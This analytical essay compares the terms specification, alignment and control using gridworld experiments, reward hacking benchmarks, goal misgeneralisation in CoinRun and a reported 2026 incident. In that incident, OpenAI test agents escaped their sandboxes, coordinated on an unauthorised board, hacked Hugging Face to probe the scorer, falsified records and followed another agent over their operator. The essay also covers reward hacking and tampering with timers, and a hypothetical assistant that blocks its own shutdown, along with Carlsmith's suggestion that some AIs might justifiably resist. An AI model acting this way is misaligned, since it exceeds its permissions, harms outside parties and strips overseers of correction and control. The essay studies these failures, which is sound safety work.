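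One board is a small version of the boat race. The agent loses one point with every step and gains three for moving clockwise onto an arrow. An agent that keeps moving onto an arrow and back gains one point every two steps, or 50 over an episode of 100 steps. Driving round the track earns the same total, so the agent has no reason under R to prefer either behaviour. R\* measures progress round the track, and an agent that goes back and forth makes none.

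On another board, the agent should water tomatoes, and R counts the tomatoes that look watered to the agent. If the agent puts a bucket over its head, every tomato looks watered. A third board has a shortcut across a forbidden tile. R subtracts 30 points for stepping on the tile only if a supervisor is present, which happens half the time, but R\* always subtracts them. On a fourth board, the quickest way to the goal pushes a box where nobody can retrieve it, which lowers R\* but not R.

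Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each board. Both earned high rewards but scored badly on R\*. They moved back and forth over one arrow, used the bucket, took the short cut when the supervisor was away and pushed the box to a spot from which they could not move it back.

A2C and Rainbow behaved differently on a fifth board. The agent had to cross a cell that switched it off half the time, but it could first step on a button that disabled the switch. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow didn't after a small change to how it learned from interrupted actions. The same flawed reward can therefore lead to different behaviour, depending on the learning method.

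The test may seem unfair, because the agents had no way to see R\* and so couldn't know, for example, that the bucket wasn't an ingenious sprinkler system. Leike and colleagues reply that designers will often get a reward wrong, so agents should do what the designers intended even when the reward doesn't match it. They also accept that the agents weren't at fault, since neither algorithm had any way to handle such problems. The results therefore show what happens when an algorithm maximises a flawed reward with no other evidence about what people want, but they are little evidence of how clever A2C and Rainbow were.

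Leike and colleagues think specification problems may deserve higher priority than robustness problems, because robustness problems tend to correct themselves. An agent that keeps falling into lava can earn more reward by learning to avoid it, but it gains nothing by repairing a faulty reward function.

### Reward hacking in language models

Language models have much more information about human wishes than A2C had, so they might infer what a board's designers intended. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models on the same boards, presented as text. The prompts listed the available actions but did not state the task.

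On the board with the supervisor, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 points on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao count this as specification gaming. However, all four models took the short cut whether or not the supervisor was there, so they often incurred the penalty. A model trying to cheat would have gone the long way round when the supervisor was watching, so these models may not have understood the tile.

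The boat race is also hard to interpret. GPT-5-mini got stuck moving between two cells but earned only 9.43 of about 50 possible points, so it neither raced well nor gained much by cheating. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without being told to, and its hidden score was 48.42. A related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored −9.06. When Çağatan and Zhao told it to complete laps, its score rose to 21.96, so the missing instruction explained only part of the failure.

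A good hidden score can also mislead. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the board with the off switch, apparently because it accepted being switched off, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch for an object to collect.

The stronger evidence comes from training experiments in which Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning on smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The visible reward went up, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. The models were competent enough at the start to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one. Prompting them to explore more did not solve this.

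*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests models on more realistic tasks that involve using software tools. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both since replaced by newer models, to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Some models, including OpenAI's o1, tried to change a task's constraints to succeed, especially on harder versions. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks with no recorded exploits, so a high success rate doesn't require cheating.

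*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3's exploit rate was 0.6%. The comparison suggests that this kind of training can encourage exploits, but it covers only one family of models. The survey also warns against combining rates from different tests into one figure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that some models used cached answers or tampered with the timer measuring their speed. How often a model does this depends partly on whether it can see the scoring code, so a 0% rate on one benchmark doesn't mean that the model never cheats.

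### Learning the objective from people

If an objective is too hard to write down, a system could learn it instead. People can often recognise a good result that they couldn't define. Rudner and Toner mention a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip after people compared hundreds of pairs of videos and chose the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) takes this approach further and assumes that systems can learn users' intentions accurately enough to avoid specification problems in practice.

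Leike and colleagues agree that the problem would disappear if a learned reward matched R\*. But a learned reward is a proxy too. In one experiment, people watched a robot hand through a camera and judged whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which led people to sincerely but wrongly judge that it had grasped the object.

Großmann cites an experiment in which stronger optimisation of a learned reward at first improved the results and then made them worse, as Goodhart's law predicts. A company could stop training before the results got worse if it had a more reliable measure to check them against, but companies often use a learned reward because they lack such a measure.

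Another approach, inverse reward design, treats the designers' written objective only as evidence of what they want. If the manager chose to score closed tickets when every ticket was about a late parcel, an assistant that gets its first ticket about a dangerous toaster should suspect that her score didn't account for such cases, and ask. Like Russell's uncertain machines, such systems are more likely to accept correction. However, Rudner and Toner warn that none of these approaches guarantees that a system's behaviour will match the ideal specification.

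### When a correct reward teaches the wrong goal

A system trained on a correct objective may still learn the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game. In the original game, described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

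Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels with the coin in its usual place at the end, and gave it 10 points for collecting the coin. They then tested it on levels with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to move right, which had always led to the coin during training.

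Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by comparing two explanations of an agent's behaviour. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward, and the other is that it is a device with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new situation, but its behaviour is more probable under the first explanation than the second. An agent that immediately jumped into a pit would show a different kind of failure.

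An agent can hit a coin by accident, so counting collected coins is not enough to show that it was seeking them. *CoinRun* (2023), a separate replication, trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could come from the agent being better at staying alive.

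When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication, in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of each level could find them anywhere. The support company could try the same remedy by including training tickets from customers whose problems were solved but who never wrote back, though it would first have to suspect that the assistant was learning to seek thanks.

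Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to teach real skill, and a proxy that correlates with the reward during training but not afterwards. They consider these conditions common. Agents may also find the proxy easier to learn than the real goal, or get feedback on it more often. In another of their games, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. When there were later twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which wasted time.

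### Outer and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) considers what happens if training produces a mesa-optimiser, a model that is itself an optimiser and searches for actions that do well by its own objective. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the programmers want, and inner alignment means that the mesa-optimiser's objective matches the training objective.

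These terms roughly fit DeepMind's scheme. Outer alignment concerns the step from the ideal specification to the design, and inner alignment concerns the step from the design to the behaviour, but only for models that are optimisers. The CoinRun agent may not be an optimiser. It could have many learned reactions that happen to move it to the right. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour, so their experiment demonstrates it either way, but it doesn't prove that the agent had an inner objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

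Tampering is also hard to classify. Suppose the assistant finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own satisfaction scores. DeepMind's 2018 scheme treats this as a gap between the design and the behaviour, because the manager never meant to reward rewritten scores. But one could also call it a failure of outer alignment, because the program that calculates the reward does reward them. Which label applies depends on whether the design specification is the rule the manager had in mind or the code that runs.

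### Is goal misgeneralisation a specification problem?

Many researchers say goal misgeneralization is not a specification problem. DeepMind (2022) contrasts it with specification gaming because it can occur even when a system trains with a correct specification. This narrower use of the term conflicts with DeepMind's own 2018 scheme, which counted any difference between the design specification and the revealed specification as a specification problem. Leike and colleagues' test supports the narrower use. In CoinRun, the reward (R) matches what the researchers want (R\*) on every level, wherever the coin is, so the failure is one of robustness.

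The narrower use helps in practice because it separates failures that need different fixes. In CoinRun, the reward was already correct, so rewriting it would not have helped, and the researchers had to change the levels instead.

However, there is a good argument that the specification in CoinRun was incomplete, if "specification" includes everything the designers gave the agent to learn from. Designers convey what they want through the training examples as well as the reward. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go right" earned identical rewards on every training level, so the agent could not learn from its training which one the researchers meant.

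Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues strengthens this argument. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials, not counting those where the red line was in its way, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether it had learned the wrong goal depends on whether the designers wanted it to find lines or yellow things. The training reward did not distinguish between these goals, so someone has to consult the designers' intentions before calling the behaviour a failure.

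The narrow use of the term is clearest where a reward covers every possible situation, as in a game. It is harder to apply to a language model that learns from people's ratings, because nobody has rated its answers to new questions. A reward model will score those answers, but the score may be wrong. If the language model then behaves badly, it may be impossible to tell whether it has departed from a correct specification or followed a faulty one.

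### Specification in formal verification

Software engineers use "specification" in another sense, to mean a statement of what a program must do. DeepMind's *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* explains that a bug is any behaviour inconsistent with the specification. Engineers' usual task is to check whether the program meets it.

For a neural network, such a specification is a relationship that must always hold between inputs and outputs. Testing can find violations but can't rule them out, because there are too many possible inputs to check. Formal verification tries to rule them out by calculating limits on the output. Suppose a simple model sets a customer's refund by adding half the price of the item to ten dollars for each point of a complaint score. If prices go up to $60 and complaint scores go up to 2, the largest possible refund is $30 + $20, or $50, which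 proves that the model stays within a $50 limit on every possible ticket.

The method can fail to prove facts that are true. If customers with expensive items never have high complaint scores, the largest refund might be $40, but this calculation would not prove it. Proving tighter limits takes more work, and DeepMind says that verification methods do not easily scale to modern networks.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes applying the idea to an AI system's effects on the world. It combines a mathematical model of how the system affects its surroundings with a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks the system against both. Großmann points out that the guarantee is only as good as the specification and the world model. A verifier could prove that the support assistant never closes a ticket without sending a polite reply, and the useless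 letters would still pass. Verification therefore addresses whether the system's behaviour matches its design, but the manager still has to ask for the right thing.

### When the ideal itself is unclear

DeepMind's scheme begins with an ideal specification, as if the designers had already decided what they wanted and only had to express it. Großmann doubts this and distinguishes three specification problems.

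The normative problem is to decide what the target should be. Suppose three managers rank the assistant's aims. The first ranks them speed, quality, low cost; the second, quality, low cost, speed; and the third, low cost, speed, quality. Two of the three prefer speed to quality, two prefer quality to low cost, and two prefer low cost to speed. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, and the managers have no ideal specification to write down until they choose another way to decide. Großmann cites related results from social choice theory, which show that no single objective can meet every reasonable demand.

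The epistemic problem is to find out what people actually want and what an action will lead to. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve the way a protein binds to its target. The work looks harmless, but if a new disease later turns out to depend on a very similar binding process, the same knowledge could help someone cause harm. Even if the designers had been perfectly clear about what they wanted, they would not have known that this job conflicted with it.

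The dynamic problem is that the target changes, sometimes because of the AI system. If the assistant gives small refunds readily, customers who would once have been happy with a repair may come to expect money. Their satisfaction scores then reflect wishes that the assistant helped create. Großmann calls this performative target shift. Changing people's expectations isn't always bad, since good service also changes them, so the company would have to decide which influences it considers legitimate, which is the normative problem again.

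### Written descriptions of behaviour

AI developers now also write down what they want from their models in ordinary language. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, including whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude sets out the values and principles the company wants Claude to follow. Both companies revise these documents, so behaviour that follows one version can violate another.

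Such a document can state wishes, such as being tactful or respecting a customer's privacy, that would be very hard to turn into a formula. But it doesn't fit easily into DeepMind's scheme, because it comes between the ideal and the design. The developer still has to turn the words into training. Großmann describes one method, Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the feedback a model learns from. Suppose the document asks the support assistant to be thorough, and the model that gives the feedback tends to score long replies highly. The assistant may learn to write long replies, even though the document was right and the assistant learned exactly what the feedback taught it.

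The document can therefore fail to express what the company wants, the feedback can fail to reflect the document, and the assistant can fail to learn from the feedback. If the document is published, outsiders can still compare the assistant's behaviour with it and point out differences, which they can't do with an unpublished reward. But people have to judge whether a reply was tactful, so outsiders can't verify this the way they could verify a $50 limit.

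It may also not be enough for each model to follow the wording of its specification when working alone. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow Claude's constitution. Models working together as an organisation achieved business goals more effectively than single models did, but their solutions followed the constitution's ethical principles less well. The experiment didn't establish that each model followed the constitution perfectly on its own, so some of the problem may come from the individual models.

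## The three terms applied to the same cases

An assistant can meet the standard for one term and fail the standard for another. Six versions of the support assistant show where this happens.

Five of the cases are familiar: the assistant that closes tickets by sending useless letters, the one that learned to seek thanks although its objective was sound, the one that cancelled both kettles, the one that aims for a high satisfaction score but is confined by restrictions, and the one that stalls refunds on the company's orders. The confined assistant is hostile only in the sense that it would act against the company if it could.

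In the last version, which is new, the company has recalled its dangerous toasters, and the manager wants to switch the assistant off overnight to update it. The assistant works out that some owners will write in during the night and get no warning. It sincerely wants to protect them, so it blocks the shutdown and keeps answering tickets.

When the control problem is applied to a support-desk assistant instead of a superintelligence, the question is whether the company has made sure that the assistant won't act against it. The other columns of the table cover whether the assistant is trying to do what the company wants, whether running it is good for everyone it affects, and whether the company has stated its wishes correctly, which is the specification problem in the narrow sense.

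| The assistant | Control problem | Intent alignment | Outcome alignment | Specification problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends useless letters | Unsolved, though easy to fix | Depends on what it understands | Fails | Unsolved |
| Seeks thanks | Unsolved | Fails | Fails | Solved |
| Cancels both kettles | Solved, if the company can correct it | Passes | Fails this time | Solved by the company, not by the customer |
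| Wants a high score but is confined | Solved while the restrictions hold | Fails | Passes so far | Can't tell from its behaviour |
| Stalls refunds on orders | Solved | Passes | Fails | Solved |
| Refuses to be switched off | Unsolved, but disputed | Fails, but disputed | Passes if its judgement is good | Depends on what the manager stated |

Several of these verdicts need defending.

### An assistant that asks about a bad instruction

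The letters alone don't show whether the first assistant is aligned in Christiano's sense. If it understands that the manager wants problems solved and sends letters anyway to earn points, it isn't trying to do what she wants. If it believes that she only wants an empty queue, it has made the same kind of mistake as the one about the kettles.

Now suppose the assistant notices the difference. Before it sends any letters, it tells the manager that it could close hundreds of tickets a day without helping anyone, and asks whether she wants that. The assistant seems to be aligned even though its objective was misspecified, because it was trying to do what she wanted and treated her instruction as evidence of what that was.

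Someone who uses "specification" in the broad sense could object that nothing was misspecified, because the manager's wishes got across in the end. In DeepMind's three-part scheme, the ideal specification is solved problems, the design specification is closed tickets, and the specification revealed by the assistant's behaviour is solved problems. The design differs from both of the others, which gives the odd result that there are two specification problems in an assistant that is doing what the manager wants. If she repaired only the gap between the design and the behaviour, she would get an assistant that sends letters.

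A better objection is that the assistant probably asks because its developer trained it to find out what operators mean, in which case the developer's specification was good and only the manager's was bad. This is right, and it means that when we call something "misspecified" we need to say whose specification is at fault. But the manager still failed to state what she wanted, and the assistant's alignment made up for her failure.

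If the score only appears in a monthly report, the assistant can go on asking questions. If she also uses the score to train the assistant, the training will tend to weaken that habit, because asking questions takes time the assistant could have used to close tickets. An aligned assistant can therefore stay aligned more easily when given a bad instruction than when trained on a bad reward.

Asking also requires somebody who can answer. If the manager is asleep, the assistant has to guess or stop. If she replies that letters are fine, an assistant that complies is no better for the customers than the one that stalls refunds.

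### Mistakes, bad orders and a refusal

In the kettle case, the company's objective of helping customers was sound. But the customer wrote "my order" when she had two orders, so her message poorly specified what she wanted, though she wasn't the operator. The control problem is solved here only because the mistake is small and the company can send another kettle. A far more capable system that meant well could still make a mistake that badly harmed its makers before they could correct it, and Bostrom's control problem would then be unsolved.

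The assistant that stalls refunds is aligned with the company and not with the customers. In Christiano's idealised sense of "wants", it might not be aligned with the company either, since the company might not want to cheat its customers if it thought harder about it. But some operators would still want to cheat their customers after thinking hard about it. An AI that helps them do so is aligned with them in his sense, and the customers will not benefit if it understands the operators' wishes better.

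The assistant that blocks its own shutdown is the most difficult case, because Bostrom's definition concerns the project's interests, and the company may well be better off if its customers avoid electric shocks. This is still a control failure, even if the assistant arguably didn't act against the company this time. The control problem is about *ensuring* that an AI won't act against its makers, and a company that can't switch off its assistant has no protection when the assistant is wrong. The failure is even clearer by Russell's and Yampolskiy's standards, which require that people stay in control.

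This assistant is benevolent, but it isn't intent-aligned with the company, which is what Christiano means by "aligned". The manager might have kept it running if she had thought of the toaster owners, but an assistant that was trying to do what she wanted would have told her about them first, which would have taken almost no effort. Since it blocked the shutdown instead, the better explanation is that it is trying to protect the customers, whether or not she agrees. If she were unreachable and a customer were about to plug in a toaster, blocking the shutdown would be consistent with intent alignment.

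### Does one problem contain another?

The cases show that solving one problem doesn't automatically solve the others. The company controls the confined assistant without having aligned it. It specified its wishes correctly to the assistant that seeks thanks, but that assistant still ended up with the wrong goal. The assistant that asks is aligned despite a bad specification. The confined assistant also produces good outcomes with bad motives, while the two that cancel kettles and stall refunds produce bad outcomes with good motives, if loyalty to the company counts as a good motive.

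Christiano and the CeSIA textbook present alignment as one approach to the control problem. This description fits intent alignment fairly well, because an operator has much less need to restrict an AI that is trying to do what the operator wants. But achieving intent alignment can still leave the control problem unsolved, because an AI that is trying to help can make a disastrous mistake.

Outcome alignment does not fit this nesting, because it covers something that the control problem, as Bostrom defines it, leaves out. A company whose assistant obeys it perfectly has solved its control problem, but the customers who never receive their refunds have not had a good outcome. Under Arbital's definition, alignment means everything needed to get good results from an AI, so keeping the AI under control is one part of alignment, which reverses the nesting.

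Specification looks like a part of alignment because a system will have the goal its designers want if the written objective matches what they want and the system's own goal matches the written objective. Hubinger and colleagues call these two steps outer and inner alignment. Correct specification is usually a good route to alignment, but an AI can be aligned without it. The assistant that asks reaches the right goal even though the manager got the first step wrong.

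Specification also matters outside alignment, because restrictions have to be specified too. Suppose the company caps each refund at $50 but forgets to limit the number of refunds. The assistant could then send one customer $1,000 in 20 refunds without breaking the rule. The fault lies in how the company stated the restriction, not in the assistant's goal. A rule that a person must approve "anything unusual" has the same weakness, since somebody has to define "unusual". Both of Bostrom's classes of method therefore depend on people correctly specifying what they want.

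### Carlsmith's definition

Carlsmith avoids some of these difficulties by including control in the definition of alignment. His version of the alignment problem concerns superintelligent AI, which he defines as AI with vastly better cognitive abilities than any human expert. The first goal, "safety", is to avoid a loss of control, in which AI systems that seek power against people's intentions become the dominant actors on Earth, with humans sidelined or dead. The second, "benefits", is to gain access to the main good things that superintelligence could do, such as curing diseases.

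Failing on Safety means failing on the alignment problem. To solve the problem, people must achieve Safety and Benefits, build superintelligent agents, and become able to use those agents' main beneficial abilities safely. People who build no such agents have "avoided" the problem, and Carlsmith thinks humanity was doing this when he wrote. People who build them but can use them safely only for certain tasks, or under extreme restrictions, have "handled" it. Avoiding or handling the problem can count as a kind of success. People might get most of the benefits from less worrying tools, such as AI systems with narrow skills, and Carlsmith thinks they should accept safety without the benefits if necessary.

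He deliberately doesn't specify what the AI's motives must be, which changes the verdict on the confined assistant. On the smaller scale of the support desk, the company has solved the problem if the restrictions still let it get the assistant's best work on every kind of ticket, even though the assistant would cheat if it could. If the restrictions leave the assistant fit only for simple questions, the company has merely handled the problem. Under Christiano's definition, the assistant is misaligned in both cases.

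The cancelled kettles don't count against the company under Carlsmith's definition, because he means the performance an AI achieves when it tries its hardest to do the task in the desired way, and this assistant was trying. The assistant that sends letters isn't seeking power, so it poses no danger of a loss of control, but the company isn't getting that assistant's best work.

Carlsmith says an AI has "gone rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. An AI general that invades another country on a dictator's orders hasn't gone rogue, but it would if it then refused to hand back the army. By the same test, the assistant that stalls refunds isn't rogue, but the benevolent one that blocks its shutdown is. Carlsmith doesn't assume that going rogue is always wrong. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, he thinks some of them might be justified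 in resisting, and he worries that his work could help people control them unjustly.

His definition therefore depends on results, as Arbital's does, but it allows some that Arbital's would not. Benefits requires only that some people *could* use superintelligence well. A totalitarian regime that has safe access to it and uses it for oppression has solved the alignment problem in Carlsmith's sense. He also admits that one developer could solve the problem when another developer's rogue AI is already loose, too late to prevent a loss of control. He keeps the definition this narrow because he regards aligning a superintelligence and deciding what to do with it as separate tasks.

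The definition depends on what users and designers intended, which can be unclear. Carlsmith imagines that a company's written rules imply that its AI should lie about itself when it thinks a terrorist is questioning it, although the people who wrote the rules never considered that situation. He asks whether they would clearly have rejected the behaviour after a little thought. This test works for an AI that starts killing people, but much less well for one that tells a lie they might have accepted. Großmann's objection to judging intentions in hindsight applies to Carlsmith, but less than to most, because he lists in advance the kinds of behaviour that worry him, including resisting shutdown and seeking unauthorised resources.

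Carlsmith also rejects the demand for what he calls complete alignment, in which an AI fully shares the values people would hold after ideal reflection. The demand makes sense to people who think that neither outside limits nor inner rules such as "don't lie" could restrain a superintelligence, and that even slightly wrong values would therefore ruin the future. Carlsmith expects both to help. How good an AI's values have to be thus depends partly on how well control works, so there is reason to doubt any estimate of alignment's difficulty that ignores control.

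### Dividing the terms by what people change

By contrast, the forum post *Separating the “control problem” from the “alignment problem”* distinguishes the two terms. It uses "control" only for measures that limit damage and keep people able to contain an AI agent without directly affecting its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Examples include monitoring, limits on the agent's money or processing speed, and a kill switch. "Alignment" covers measures that do affect the policy, such as specifying rewards correctly or training the agent in more varied environments.

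The post sorts examples into a two-by-two table, with aligned and misaligned on one axis and "in control" and "loss of control" on the other. One set of examples uses superheroes. Superman is aligned and under human control if he encourages people to fit him with a kill switch. If he strives to help humanity but refuses to be accountable to it, he is aligned but out of control. Homelander, a villainous counterpart, is misaligned, and people control him only if they have forced a kill switch on him.

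The confined assistant belongs with the restrained Homelander, and the one that blocks its shutdown belongs with the unaccountable Superman. The table is most useful for the second case because it has a place for an AI that does good and that nobody can stop. The post's author expects such AIs to matter a great deal. The author thinks that control tools would be useless against systems far more capable than people, so the purpose of these tools is to give people time to work on alignment, and that humanity may later have to live with aligned AIs it doesn't really control.

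The division has two weak points. The post first defines control as a way of "ensuring an AI agent is aligned" without changing its policy, but its standard example of control without alignment is a misaligned agent behind a kill switch. The definition works better without the reference to alignment. The two sides of the table also aren't independent, since Superman is under control partly because his good character leads him to accept the kill switch.

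It can also be hard to tell whether a measure changes an AI's policy. If the company tells the confined assistant that somebody reads all its messages, the assistant will behave better, but its policy may always have been to behave well when watched. In that case, the monitoring counts as control. If the company later trains the assistant to avoid whatever the monitor flags, it is using the same monitor for alignment.

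For Carlsmith, a kill switch can therefore be part of a solution to the alignment problem if it makes an AI safe to use, whereas the post classes it as control whatever it achieves. Carlsmith says Gabriel suggested that "control" might be a better name for what Carlsmith calls Safety. Carlsmith saw a drawback in this, because some people now use "control" to mean removing an AI's options for causing a catastrophe, while Safety can come from a combination of its options and its motives.

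### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The agents were supposed to work separately in sandboxes, virtual computers that restrict what a program can reach. Instead, many of them communicated with one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

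METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used a message board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it was one of the models involved. They warn that it made mistakes and may have been too charitable to the agents.

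The case for "misalignment" rests on what the agents understood. According to METR, the instructions made clear that an agent should use only the specified weakness. In the transcripts that the investigators checked for this, agents often recognised that they were doing something unintended, and none concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the job. One decided to carry on because "task impossible, peers doing it". Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. This evidence counts against an early report by Fortune (2026) that the AI didn't know it was hacking and "was just completing a task".

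This is quite unlike the mistake with the kettles. According to The Decoder, an earlier METR report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, which would exclude an honest misunderstanding. The Hugging Face agents also fit Carlsmith's description of going rogue, because they sought unauthorised access that no one, including OpenAI, had intended them to have. People eventually stopped them, so this was still very far from the loss of control he fears.

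Their behaviour is harder to explain as simple selfishness. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one that hesitated because its user hadn't asked it to attack an outside company. Another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes, and the first agent wrote, "GO authorization arrived!" It was obeying the other agent rather than its operator. This is easy to state using Christiano's definition, which always includes the person whose wishes count.

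If the problem is described as misalignment, a natural remedy is to change what agents are disposed to do. OpenAI plans to train its models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources and to stay within their original task and permissions, even when they encounter new tools or persuasive peers. Training might well help, since not all the agents had the same disposition, and a few saw what was happening, judged it unethical and left.

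### How far "reward hacking" fits

In its technical report, OpenAI calls the agents' behaviour reward hacking, and much of the evidence supports this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, says that within about four hours the agents had a universal method for working out the flags without doing the tasks.

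The agents had read about the test and believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had got the flags, so they didn't simply hand them in. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, this was the main motive of about 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives often overlap. Many agents were also interested in falsifying their own records, nearly always to fool the scorer rather than people.

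The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. The attack was an attempt at reward hacking, but it did nothing for their scores. It isn't a clear case of specification gaming either, because the wording of the agents' instructions forbade what they did. Only the scoring code had a loophole, so the term fits only if we treat the code as the specification.

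The term "specification problem" fits the model's earlier training better. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time, but the page it was using had no way to set the time. It gave itself powers it wasn't meant to have, changed the time and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that probing outside permitted limits became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. Rewarding the agent for the right time on the post, regardless of how it got there, was a specification failure, and it may have taught the model a general habit of going outside its limits.

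Someone who sees the incident as reward hacking will want to repair the tasks and the scoring. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders, programs that score an agent's work, to assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward agents that recognise a broken task and then ask for clarification or stop safely. OpenAI is in effect trying to train the assistant that asks about a bad instruction, and to stop the reward from weakening that habit. This also requires that the agent have a way to ask. One agent that came across evidence of the breach considered reporting it, and wrote in its reasoning, "We can notify? No user."

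Removing the impossible tasks would be simpler and might have prevented this attack. But it wouldn't explain why the agents looked for a way to cheat when they couldn't succeed honestly, and agents will also encounter impossible tasks in ordinary work.

### Containment and the overlap between remedies

Other facts could be described as "failed containment", whatever the agents were trying to do. The sandboxes didn't keep them in. OpenAI didn't use all of its customer safeguards in these tests, partly because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. Its monitors that read models' written reasoning weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

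People also had warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several and failed to act on them. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an earlier run of the same test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After agents caused an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

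The remedies in this case are what Bostrom calls capability control, and they don't depend on changing the agents' goals. OpenAI is isolating its sandboxes more strictly, cutting internet access and adding overlapping defences so that one failure doesn't expose everything. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests where its more capable models use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a very serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

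The choice of label depended partly on what each group examined. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July, it filed the announcement under "Security" and called the breach a "security incident". METR and Redwood investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. Their report therefore provides strong evidence about misalignment but almost none about whether containment was the bigger failure. By late August, OpenAI had concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

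One of OpenAI's findings is hard to classify as either control or alignment. After the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to try to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and standing instructions that customers' versions have. Under the forum post's division, the reduction counts as control if the model's policy includes how it would respond to every possible instruction, because that policy hasn't changed, but as alignment if the policy is simply what the deployed system does.

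Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough without containment, because a single agent made the discovery that hundreds of others then used to get into Hugging Face. A hundredth of 700 agents is seven, though the real number could have been lower or higher, since the agents drew one another in and didn't decide independently.

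## What the vocabulary does among researchers

After the Hugging Face incident, the label people chose suggested a particular repair. Dai had feared that the term "alignment" would similarly make whatever it left out seem less important across the whole field. Confirming this would require evidence that the words researchers use change which problems they study or what they conclude. So far, surveys and counts of papers show only that vocabulary and research interests are correlated.

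### What experts know and what they fear

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and another 9%, or about ten people, were AI safety researchers. Field reached most of the safety researchers through a fellowship in Cambridge.

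The survey's respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. For each idea, they could answer that they had never heard of it, had heard of it, knew a little about it, knew a fair amount about it or knew it well.

| Idea | Meaning | Had never heard of it or only heard of it | Knew a fair amount or knew it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
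| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals | 63% | 21% |
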